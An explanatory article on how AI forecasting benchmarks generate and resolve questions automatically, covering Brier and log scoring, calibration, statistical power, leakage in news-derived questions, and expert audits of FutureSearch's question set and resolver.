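# Automatically generated forecasting questions as a test of AI judgment

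## Forecasting questions and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting question asks how likely a future event is, and sets a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters reply with a probability. After the deadline, someone records what happened, and a formula scores the probability against the outcome. Meteorologists and psychologists have tested people this way for decades. In recent years researchers have put such questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Lately they have also had the models write the questions and record the answers, which makes very large tests cheap to run. It is harder to establish whether the tests measure a model's judgment about the future. That depends first on what a question contains and how the scoring works.

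In the autumn of 2025, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research and forecasting systems, had its software write 1,499 questions about the last months of that year (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). One was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The strike is the event and 31 December is the deadline. The rules, printed in full in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), are much longer than the question. They define seven days as 168 uninterrupted hours and exclude stoppages at a single university and strikes that began before 15 October, even if they continued into the window. The sources they name are an official announcement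 by the union and reports from at least two reputable Nigerian outlets.

The clause about the start date mattered a lot, because the union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days too early to count. One forecasting agent (a language model that searches the web and reads pages in steps, here Claude Opus 4.6) wrote in an intermediate note that the question was already settled because the strike had lasted a week. It corrected the mistake later in its log. The agent's final forecast was 72%, and that of a stronger system built by FutureSearch was 30%. The answer was No. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December.

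Recording the answer to a question is called resolution, and the person or AI system that records it is called the resolver. Sometimes a question has no fair answer, for instance because the source it names never publishes the required figure. The resolver then withdraws the question, which forecasters call annulment.

### Why the future makes a good exam

Most tests of AI models have an answer key, which can end up in the text that developers train the next model on. This is one form of leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers. Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid this problem because they have no answers to leak. For this reason, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, built a continuously updated test from such questions. They argued that older collections of already-resolved questions become outdated as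 models learn about later events, and that developers' stated knowledge cut-offs may be wrong. But waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers still use past events and try to hide the answers. FutureSearch writes in its notes on the strike question's dataset that if the hiding fails, the test measures retrieval and not reasoning.

The other attraction is that a test-maker can always write more questions, because there is always more news. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* goes further and calls such a test impossible to saturate, which seems too strong. Nobody will ever score perfectly, because some of the future is down to chance, but good forecasters could all end up close to the best achievable probabilities, and the test would then no longer separate them.

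### Research and judgment

"Judgment" here means the ability to turn evidence into a forecast, not good values or taste. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes the task as combining incomplete and often conflicting evidence, working out what drives the event, and expressing the result as one calibrated probability. But a forecaster must find the evidence before weighing it, and a poor forecast can come from a failure at either stage. Bosse and colleagues therefore distinguish research difficulty, which is how hard it is to get better information, from judgment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make a better prediction from the same information. Research and judgment partly substitute for each other. For example, a forecaster who looks up how often earthquakes strike a region needs less intuition about earthquakes.

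Another FutureSearch question shows failures of both research and judgment. It asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-stalled bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, COP30, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed quickly. On its first run, the Opus 4.6 agent made 17 searches and gave a 30% chance, but none of the searches were about the summit, which was a research failure. On a second run, it came across the summit and still gave only 35%, which looks much more like a failure of judgment. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

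Researchers can separate research skill from judgment by giving every model the same file of evidence and forbidding further searches. Liptay and colleagues did this with four models on 1,417 of the FutureSearch questions, using the Brier score, on which lower is better. When each model did its own research, Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143. When both used the same file, Gemini scored 0.141 and Opus 0.153. FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* states its conclusion in its title. Most of the reversal came from Opus doing worse without its own searches, while Gemini's score barely changed. The result also depends on one set of research summaries, and a different file might have suited a different model. Still, it suggests that a good part of any single forecasting score for an agent with web access may reflect how well the agent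 searches.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average across questions. On the Nigerian strike question, the 72% forecast scored 0.72² ≈ 0.518 and the 30% forecast scored 0.30² = 0.09. A perfect score is 0, and anyone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

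The formula comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", and wanted one that gave them no reason to write down anything except what they believed. (His version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure.)

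Why it works takes one line of algebra. Suppose the event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot affect the second term on the right. The first term penalizes any distance between the report and the true probability, and it is zero only when q = p. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule with this property strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report has the best expected score.

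A reasonable-looking scoring rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* list the absolute gap between outcome and forecast, |o − q|, beside the squared one. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected absolute gap is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1. A forecaster scored this way minimizes the expected gap by forecasting 100% for any event that is more likely than not.

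The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* defines the penalty for a forecast q as −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not, so again lower is better. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the penalty is at its minimum. The two scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, moving the forecast from 90% to 99% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty (in natural logs) doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 100% on an event that fails to happen receives a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. A single answer can therefore ruin a forecaster's overall logarithmic score, which is perhaps why AI benchmarks so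 often report Brier scores.

### Calibration and refinement

An average Brier score mixes two abilities. One is calibration: of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely, do about 70% happen? The other is refinement, how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. To split the score, Bosse and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins and compute

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

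Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number in bin k, fₖ is the average forecast in that bin, and oₖ is the share of its questions that resolved Yes. The base rate ō is the share of all questions that resolved Yes. The three terms are calibration error (lower is better), refinement (higher is better, so it is subtracted), and uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. The equation is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal and a close approximation otherwise.

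Take an invented forecaster who answers 100 questions, of which 30 resolve Yes, and who only ever says 10%, 40% or 90%.

| Forecast | Questions | Resolved Yes | Observed frequency | nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² | nₖ(oₖ − ō)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.5 | 7.0 |

Dividing the totals by 100 gives a calibration error of 0.005 and a refinement of 0.070. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.070 + 0.21 = 0.145. Someone who said 30% every time would have a calibration error and refinement of 0, and a Brier score of 0.21.

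Good calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill. In Liptay and colleagues' comparison of four agents, Grok 4.20 had the best calibration error (0.003) but the worst Brier score (0.165), because its refinement was only 0.039, against 0.073 for Opus 4.6. They liken Grok to a meteorologist who always quotes London's base rate for rain and never looks at a radar.

In the set of 1,417 questions, 27.3% resolved Yes, so a constant forecast of 27.3% would score about 0.198. This is a better zero-skill baseline than the often-quoted 0.25, which is too easy to beat, although knowing the base rate in advance takes a little foresight. As an example of a strong score, FutureSearch (2026) reports 0.116 for Claude Opus 5 on 2,015 newer yes-or-no questions, with a 95% interval from 0.107 to 0.125.

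### How many questions a comparison needs

Each question has a single outcome, which does not reveal how probable that outcome was. If an event has a true probability of 70%, whether it happens is only weak evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has only a small expected advantage over a forecast of 60%. If the event happens, the 60% forecast receives a penalty of 0.16 and the 70% forecast a penalty of 0.09, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. If it does not happen, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.49, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. Weighted by their chances, these differences average to an advantage of 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Averaging over n independent questions divides that standard deviation by the square root of n. The advantage therefore equals two standard errors,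 the usual threshold for a result that is unlikely to be luck, at roughly 340 questions. Even then a test would detect the advantage only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection takes about 660 questions. On 100 questions, the worse forecaster comes out ahead in roughly 12% of cases.

A Brier gain of 0.010 corresponds to an advantage of ten percentage points on every question, which is not trivial. Liptay and colleagues note that it also corresponds to a 50-point advantage on one question in 25. When they compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with its predecessor using identical research and an identical prompt, the newer model led by 0.009. Even with 1,417 questions, the 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.016.

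Simulations by Metaculus support the same conclusion without assuming that every event has the same chance. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with others whose forecasts contain random error. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. The more weaker contestants there are, the more likely it is that one of them wins by luck. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that the winner of a large tournament need not be among its most accurate forecasters, even though the more accurate of any two contestants will probably score better.

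All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but the answers to real questions are often correlated. Metaculus gives the example of asking, for 15 countries, whether each will confirm infections with a new strain of mpox. If the virus spreads, many of the answers will be Yes, so the 15 questions provide less information than 15 unrelated ones. Metaculus proposes giving each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Under that formula, 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as roughly six. Metaculus concedes that the choice of weights is partly subjective, but counting all 64 in full would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

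### Superforecasters, markets and platforms

A Brier score of 0.12 means little by itself, because easy questions produce low scores for everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting sunrises, where a perfect record is unimpressive. Gneiting and Raftery state more formally that scores can be compared directly only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Some live benchmarks relax this requirement by statistically correcting for difficulty. To judge whether a model forecasts well, researchers therefore need other forecasters to answer the same questions, preferably humans of known ability.

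Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The idea grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Forecasting skill can be partly taught. Liptay and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which training in the project's principles improved accuracy by 6 to 12%.

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar and sells for 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%. According to *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026), these markets are appealing because their prices pool information scattered among many traders.

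Forecasting platforms ask for probabilities directly, with no trading. The best known is Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction and also employs Pro forecasters, chosen for their accuracy and clear reasoning. Markets and platforms supply questions as well as forecasts. ForecastBench drew part of its first question set from Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold. People write the questions on these sites, whereas a chain of language-model agents generated the question about the Nigerian strike.

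## How machines write forecasting questions

A program that writes forecasting questions needs a supply of topics and a way to settle each question later. Researchers get these in three ways. Some fill in a template with figures from a regularly updated database. Others give a language model a news article and have it rewrite the reported event as a question about the future. FutureSearch, whose software wrote the question about the Nigerian strike, uses agents that search the web and write questions about events that have not happened yet.

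The methods differ most in whether the answer already exists when the question is written. If it does, researchers can score forecasts at once, but the question may reveal the answer. Asking about future events prevents this, but someone then has to wait for the event and work out what happened.

### Templates over data series

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Karger and colleagues build the rest from five data sources: ACLED (protests and conflict around the world), DBnomics (public statistics), FRED (economic figures), Yahoo Finance (share prices) and Wikipedia. They write a question template for each kind of series, and a program fills in the blanks. Of the 4,375 dataset questions in their original question bank, 3,220 came from ACLED.

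One of the DBnomics series comes from the French weather service and gives the average temperature for each day at Abbeville, a town in northern France. The template asks how likely it is that Abbeville's average for one date will be above its average for another, and leaves both dates blank. On 12 July 2024 the program generated a question set and stored that day's value, 17.95°C, with the question. One blank received the date when forecasts were due, 21 July. The other received eight dates in turn, from 28 July 2024 to 19 July 2034. The rules simply point to whatever figure DBnomics publishes. One data series had become eight questions, and no language model had a hand in the wording. (Karger and colleagues did use one, GPT-4o mini, to sort questions by subject and discard poor ones.)

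The program can also join two questions, such as questions about two weather stations. The forecaster then gives a probability for each of the four possible combinations of answers. With eight dates, that makes 32 forecasts per pair. The 4,375 dataset questions yield more than 5.4 million pairs.

These large numbers are a bit misleading. A January day in northern France is almost certain to be colder than a July day, so the version of the Abbeville question for 17 January 2025 tests very little. Four other versions compare 21 July 2024 with a July day in a later year, so their answers all depend heavily on whether 21 July 2024 was warm for the season. If it was, all four answers are more likely to be No. Bosse and colleagues object to templates because, they say, recurring data produces questions that are highly correlated or fairly trivial. That seems fair for the Abbeville question, but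 less obviously so for another of ForecastBench's examples, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, because answering it could take some knowledge of Niger.

### Turning news into questions

News articles cover far more kinds of event than a handful of databases, and they also report what happened. Daily Oracle, an earlier system presented in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025), uses them to generate questions. Each day it selects six articles, three at random and three from the day's most heavily covered stories. A model summarizes each article and picks out one event that was new on the day of publication, or skips the article if there is none. A stronger model then writes two true-or-false questions and two multiple-choice questions, with answers, and makes up three wrong options for each multiple-choice question.

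Finally, a cheaper model checks each question against seven principles. For example, the answer must be correct according to the article, nobody should have been able to look it up before the article was published, and the question must not contain information that only became known on the day of publication. Each principle is worth up to two points, and a question needs at least 13 of the 14 points to pass. Dai and colleagues ended up with 31,510 questions for 2020 to 2024, or about 17 a day.

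One of the articles, from 6 May 2024, reported that Minnesota lawmakers had agreed on minimum pay for rideshare drivers of $1.27 a mile and 49 cents a minute. Uber and Lyft said they would leave if the plan became law. The model turned this into a question about how the two companies would respond "if the proposed rideshare regulations become law in Minnesota by May 2024". The stored answer is that they will plan to leave the market. The wrong options are that they will adjust their prices, develop an alternative service together, or cut back without leaving.

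It is not a very good question, because the answer is based on what the companies said that day, before the plan had become law. In the same article, the majority leader of the state's House of Representatives pointed out that the companies had made similar threats elsewhere and stayed. A forecaster who thought they were bluffing would be marked wrong even if that was true.

The true-or-false questions have a different problem, because the model must write one question with the answer Yes and one with the answer No for every article. This keeps the set balanced, but it also means that about half the answers are Yes, whatever happens in the world. It can also lead to strange wording. One question with the answer No is whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. Another, with the answer Yes, is whether a House committee will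 vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. Few people would have thought to ask about a unanimous vote beforehand, so the word "unanimously" is a clue that the answer is Yes.

Dai and colleagues tried to prevent clues like this. They told the model not to ask whether North Korea will "continue" to send balloons of rubbish to South Korea, because the balloons themselves were news that day. They also told it not to ask whether newly discovered children's drawings at Pompeii will go on public display, and suggested asking instead whether children's sketches of violent scenes will be discovered there by May 2024. The suggested question is hardly better, since nobody would ask it unless someone had just found the sketches.

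Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used the same basic idea on a larger scale, mainly to train models. Their questions offer no list of options. The forecaster has to name a person, place or thing and give the probability that the name is right. They collected 248,321 articles from five outlets, and the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions about each. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked that the article settled each question beyond dispute, that the question looked forward in time, and that it had only one correct answer. If several questions about an article passed, it picked the best. Few of the drafts survived all the stages:

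| Stage | Questions left | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 | 100% |
| Passed the check against the article | 295,274 | 40% |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 | 20% |
| Unsuitable answer types, such as numbers, removed | 62,279 | 8% |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

Chandak and colleagues give an example of a question generated from a *Guardian* live blog of 17 July 2025, the day Ukraine's parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. The question is "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine", with that day as the deadline. The one-sentence background mentions that parliament is scheduled to vote on the appointment. Under the rules, the answer must be the person's full name, and the source for it is parliament's official announcement.

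The question doesn't name Svyrydenko, but a forecaster still learns from it that Ukraine will have a new prime minister by mid-July. Chandak and colleagues gave their models news only up to a month before the deadline, and someone reading the news in June might not have expected a change. Any question that takes an article's main event for granted gives away similar information.

The recorded date can also be wrong, because newspapers sometimes report events late. The answer may then appear in older articles that the forecaster is allowed to read. The program uses the earlier of the article's publication date and a date proposed by the model, which does not help if both are too late. Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search look for the true dates for their test questions, which were supposed to cover May to August 2025. They kept only the 64% that had not resolved before that period.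 They did not do this for the training questions because of the cost.

### Removing answers from the question text

More than 40% of the selected questions had a much cruder leak. They contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade it. This can happen, for instance, in the part of the rules that describes the expected format. The Ukraine question would have been useless if it had asked for "a full name, such as Yulia Svyrydenko".

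Chandak and colleagues therefore added a stage to remove leaked answers. A model reads the stored answer and checks the background, source, date and answer format in turn for that answer or anything close to it. If it finds a leak, it rewrites only that passage, using a generic substitute such as the sample name "Jane Doe" in one finished question. It is instructed not to change the title. A program then searches for the exact answer and discards any question that still contains it. The model removed about 90% of the leaks, and the whole stage discarded 6,760 questions, about 4% of those that reached it.

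Filtering the questions had a large effect on training. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the text. It improved when they trained it on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed, and improved more when they trained it on just 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters.

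But this stage works best on leaks that give the answer outright, and hints can survive. In the "Jane Doe" question, the forecaster must name who will give Harvard one week to produce records about its exchange visitors. The answer is Marco Rubio, then US Secretary of State, and the question's background mentions that the Secretary of State periodically issues directives to universities on this subject. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had given Harvard an earlier deadline of 72 hours. Late in training it answered Rubio, with the explanation that the background pointed to the Secretary of State.

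Chandak and colleagues correctly list this as an example of the model going from incorrect to correct, but the model improved here by reading the question better. Training on questions with hints like this could make a model look better at forecasting than it is, at least on other questions from the same generator.

### Web-research agents

FutureSearch also starts mostly from news articles, but uses them only for ideas about what might happen next. Bosse and colleagues generated their questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025, and asked for ones that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December.

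Each question begins with a seed, which is any text that suggests a subject. Seeds are used because language models are bad at thinking of subjects by themselves. The models repeat themselves, choose topics too broad for a precise question, or stray from current events. Of the 2,500 seeds, 2,000 were news articles, 1,800 found through GDELT and 200 through Media Cloud, two projects that collect news from around the world. The other 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index.

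An agent reads each seed, searches the web and proposes up to seven proto-questions. A proto-question has a clear subject but no exact rules, so people could disagree about the outcome. The agent produced 14,073 proto-questions from the 2,500 seeds, an average of about 5.6 per seed.

Searching the web at this step is essential. In earlier experiments without it, models tended to write questions that sounded plausible but were invalid. Bosse and colleagues give the example of asking whether a space mission will take place by the end of 2025 when it has already been postponed to 2026. A model's built-in knowledge ends some time before its release, so it may not include the delay. The models also made up sources for resolving the questions. With web access, an agent can check whether a source exists and what it contains.

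Another agent then refines each proto-question into a full question with a title, background and rules. Bosse and colleagues do not trace any question from its seed to its final wording, but the rules of the Nigerian strike question show what refinement adds. The proto-question may have been little more than "Will Nigeria's university lecturers go on strike nationwide?" Several features of the final version match the instructions for this step closely:

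- The agent has to define every important term, hence the 168 uninterrupted hours.
- It has to give a start date as well as a deadline, which is what ruled out the warning strike.
- It has to be sure that a source will exist on 31 December. Nigerian newspapers would certainly cover a national strike.

The refining agent also has to make the question hard. Ideally, a reasonable forecast falls between 30% and 70%, and two excellent forecasters could differ by 20 percentage points without either being obviously wrong. If the question involves a number, the agent may change it to the value that makes the outcome most uncertain. This probably explains thresholds such as 2.05 billion bushels of US corn stocks, or 55 championship points for the Haas Formula 1 team. The instructions discourage questions about share prices, because it is hard to beat the forecast implied by option prices, and about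 earthquakes, because a forecaster can do little except look up the base rate.

Four more agents, called verifiers, then examine each refined question separately:

| Verifier | What it judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgment should improve the forecast | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Ambiguity | Whether informed people would agree on the outcome | "Great", the top of four grades |
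| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent will be able to find the answer | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
| Forecast | How likely the event is | None in the end |

The ambiguity verifier uses a checklist covering definitions, time zones, numerical cut-offs and unexpected technicalities. It also has to estimate how much ten people looking at the same source would agree. The resolvability verifier must try to open the named source and report the current value. If it fails, it should assume that a later agent will fail too. The forecast verifier was meant to catch trivial questions. Bosse and colleagues had planned to discard any question with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but they kept them all because so few had forecasts that extreme.

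The last step is deduplication. A program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups questions whose embeddings are similar. (The cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.) A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checks each group for differently worded versions of the same question. After filtering and deduplication, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the 14,073 candidates, or three questions for every five seeds.

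### Why checking is easier than writing

This process depends on language models being better at checking questions than at writing them. They probably are, because a writer has to meet every requirement at once, while a checker can take them one at a time and needs to find only one fault to reject a question. Many of the requirements are also easy to check, such as whether the link works, whether the event has already happened, and whether the deadline includes a time zone. A model may overlook these details while writing a question but judge them correctly when asked about them alone.

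The checker can also be very strict, because when there are thousands of questions, rejecting a good one does much less harm than accepting a flawed one. In a hypothetical example, if 2,000 of 10,000 drafts are sound, and the checker passes half of the sound ones and 1% of the flawed ones, it keeps 1,000 sound questions and 80 flawed ones. About 93% of the final set is then sound, compared with 20% of the drafts.

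The weak point is the 1% pass rate for flawed questions. If the checker passed 10% of them, the final set would contain 800 flawed questions, and only 56% of the set would be sound. The checkers here are language models, like the writers, and may well miss some of the same flaws. Adding more checkers helps only if they catch different flaws.

A strict resolvability verifier also skews the final set toward events that an AI agent can easily confirm, such as those with an official announcement or a public table of figures. The set will tend to underrepresent important events that leave no such record.

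### MiniBench

Automation can also make a tournament much faster. Metaculus' *MiniBench* is a series of two-week contests for forecasting bots, which are programs that use a language model to research questions and submit forecasts. Software writes and resolves the questions. According to Metaculus (2026), each round has about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes, compared with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in the main bot tournament, which runs three times a year.

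In an earlier announcement, Metaculus listed FRED, Google Trends, stock prices and its own platform as sources of questions for MiniBench, and planned to add questions written by language models later. The original questions were therefore closer to ForecastBench's dataset questions than to those written by FutureSearch's agents.

To get this speed, Metaculus says it accepts some loss of question quality, which it describes in terms of "length, diversity, and quantity", and expects slightly noisier results than in the main tournament. Bot builders can test a change and get a score within weeks, and newcomers can join without committing to a whole season.

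For a single round, "slightly noisier" may be an understatement because there are so few questions. If two forecasters say 70% and 60% about events with a 70% chance, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score about 16% of the time over 60 independent questions, and the two tie another 8% of the time. Twenty-six rounds would provide about 1,560 questions, enough to separate them fairly reliably. For a bot builder, a long run of rounds is therefore better evidence than the latest one.

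### Comparing the methods

| | Templates | News articles | Web-research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | Close to zero once the template exists | About 4 cents for training, $2.65 for testing | About 49 agent runs |
| Variety | Limited to what the databases track | As wide as the news | Wide, but an agent must be able to confirm the outcome |
| Time to resolution | 7 days to 10 years in ForecastBench | None | About two weeks to three months in FutureSearch's set |
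| Risk that the question gives away the answer | Very low | High | Very low |

The figures for news articles are what Chandak and colleagues spent divided by the number of questions they kept: $2,200 for 52,183 training questions, or about $0.04 each, and $800 for 302 test questions, or about $2.65 each. The test questions cost more because a more expensive model wrote the candidates, another model with web search checked them, and most failed a check. The $2.65 does not seem to include the time people spent on the final manual review.

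Producing the 1,499 questions took an estimated 73,000 runs of web-research agents, assuming all four verifiers checked every refined question. That total consists of 2,500 runs to propose questions, 14,073 to refine them, and 56,292 to verify them. FutureSearch calls the process expensive, but far cheaper than forecasting the questions at an expert level.

The best method depends on what the questions are for. Few sources are better than news articles for training a model on tens of thousands of varied questions, because articles cost little and the answers are available immediately. Some leakage may be tolerable in training if researchers then test the model on questions from another source. Templates are a good choice when clean, automatic resolution matters more than variety.

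The agents' questions look the most promising for measuring judgment. They cover a wide range of events, and their wording cannot reveal an outcome that does not exist yet. But this protection lasts only until the outcomes are known. The outcomes of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions were known by January 2026, so anyone who gives those questions to a newer model has to keep it from finding the answers.

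## Audits of question quality and recorded answers

All of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions had top marks from its AI verifiers. To check whether those marks could be trusted, Bosse and colleagues hired expert forecasters to judge a sample of the questions and, after the deadline, an expert to work out the answers to 100 of them by hand.

### Expert ratings

The experts accepted 75.2% of 149 questions. Another 25 (16.8%) got a "soft reject", meaning that the question would resolve but was trivial or uninteresting, and 12 (8.1%) got a "hard reject" for being ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues report 122 accepted questions, but the total and the percentage both imply 112.

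The experts rejected about one in four questions that the verifiers had called "great". The soft rejects matter less than the hard ones, because every forecaster gets nearly the same score on a trivial question, while a flawed question can give a worse forecaster the higher score. The experts hard-rejected 12 of the 149 questions, so the true share of hard rejects could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. It is hard to say whether that is good, because Bosse and colleagues report no ratings of human-written questions for comparison.

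### Re-resolving 100 questions

The second audit tested the answers. An expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, and Bosse and colleagues compared the results with those of their automatic resolver. The resolver had made four errors. It recorded one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and answers to two questions that should have been annulled.

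The expert annulled three questions in all, one of which the resolver had caught. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, which was not the question writer's fault. In the other two, the permitted sources did not publish the required figure, a fault the resolvability verifier is meant to catch.

From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the resolver gets 4.9% wrong (1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly above the raw 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary questions to each count, one with the problem and one without, so the rates become (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) and (4 + 1)/(100 + 2).

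Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, and the slowest took 55. At that pace the whole set would take about 325 hours, or eight working weeks, which is a lot but not absurd for a test meant to rank the best models.

### Is 4% better than Metaculus?

Bosse and colleagues compare their 4% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% at Metaculus, and conclude that their system's questions are at least as good as human-curated ones. The interval for their rate reaches 8.4%, so the sample does not quite rule out equal rates. More importantly, the two rates may not measure the same thing.

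Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can tell what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording is not. Before April 2023 it labeled both kinds Ambiguous. It also automatically annuls one half of every conditional pair. For example, a pair might ask how likely an event is if it rains and how likely it is if it does not, and one of those questions is annulled once the weather is known. Bosse and colleagues do not say how they handled any of these cases in their 8% figure. Many Metaculus questions also look years ahead, which leaves more time for an assumption in the rules to fail, while FutureSearch's questions could last three months at most.

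However, flaws have more chances to be found in Metaculus questions, because many forecasters have scores at stake and can complain about bad rules. A single expert checked each FutureSearch question, spending 13 minutes on average.

Metaculus' tournaments for forecasting bots make a fairer comparison, because their questions also resolve within a few months. Metaculus annulled 15 of 424 questions (3.5%) in the first quarter of 2025 and 30 of 327 (9.2%) in spring 2026. The rates are lower for questions that its Pro forecasters also answered, with two of 100 annulled in the first quarter of 2025, four of 100 in the second quarter, according to Metaculus, and one of 100 in spring 2026.

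That last figure is odd because Metaculus drew the Pro questions more or less at random from the bot questions, and a random draw would almost never include only one of 30 bad questions. Perhaps staff take more care with questions that professionals will read. In any case, 4% looks ordinary for short-range questions. FutureSearch's software seems to write rules about as well as people do, which is impressive, but the audit does not show that it writes them better.

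### How the resolver works

The automatic resolver starts with three web-research agents running Gemini 3 Pro, two with the same prompt and one with a different one. Unless all three agree, a fourth agent running Claude Opus 4.5 breaks the tie. Of the 1,499 questions, 436 resolved Yes, 1,058 No, and five were annulled.

The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When two of them outvoted the third, Opus sided with the majority 74% of the time. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allow the source. The prompt may also have contributed, because the published version allows only True or False as a resolution and mentions annulment only in the instructions to defend the answer and list possible weaknesses.

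Five annulments are far too few. If 3.9% of the questions should have been annulled, there should be about 58 annulments, and even the bottom of the interval implies 16. Dozens of questions were therefore probably recorded as Yes or No when they should have been annulled.

The tiebreaker cannot help much with this, because it is not used on the 1,368 questions on which the Gemini agents agreed. Three copies of one model will often agree on a wrong answer.

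### Proving that something did not happen

One question asked whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The reliable way to answer is to count the additions in the official database. The Gemini agents relied instead on the absence of search results reporting such additions, and answered incorrectly.

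A No usually rests on this kind of silence, and silence is worth only as much as the search. Suppose an event had a probability p of happening, and a search would find evidence of it with probability d if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that it happened anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose an event had a 30% chance of happening and a search finds no report of it. The chance that it happened anyway is 0.4% if the search would have caught it 99% of the time, but 18% if the search would have caught it only half the time. Finding no report is therefore stronger evidence on a question about an American attack on Greenland, which every newspaper would cover, than on one about a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable, which newspapers might not cover at all.

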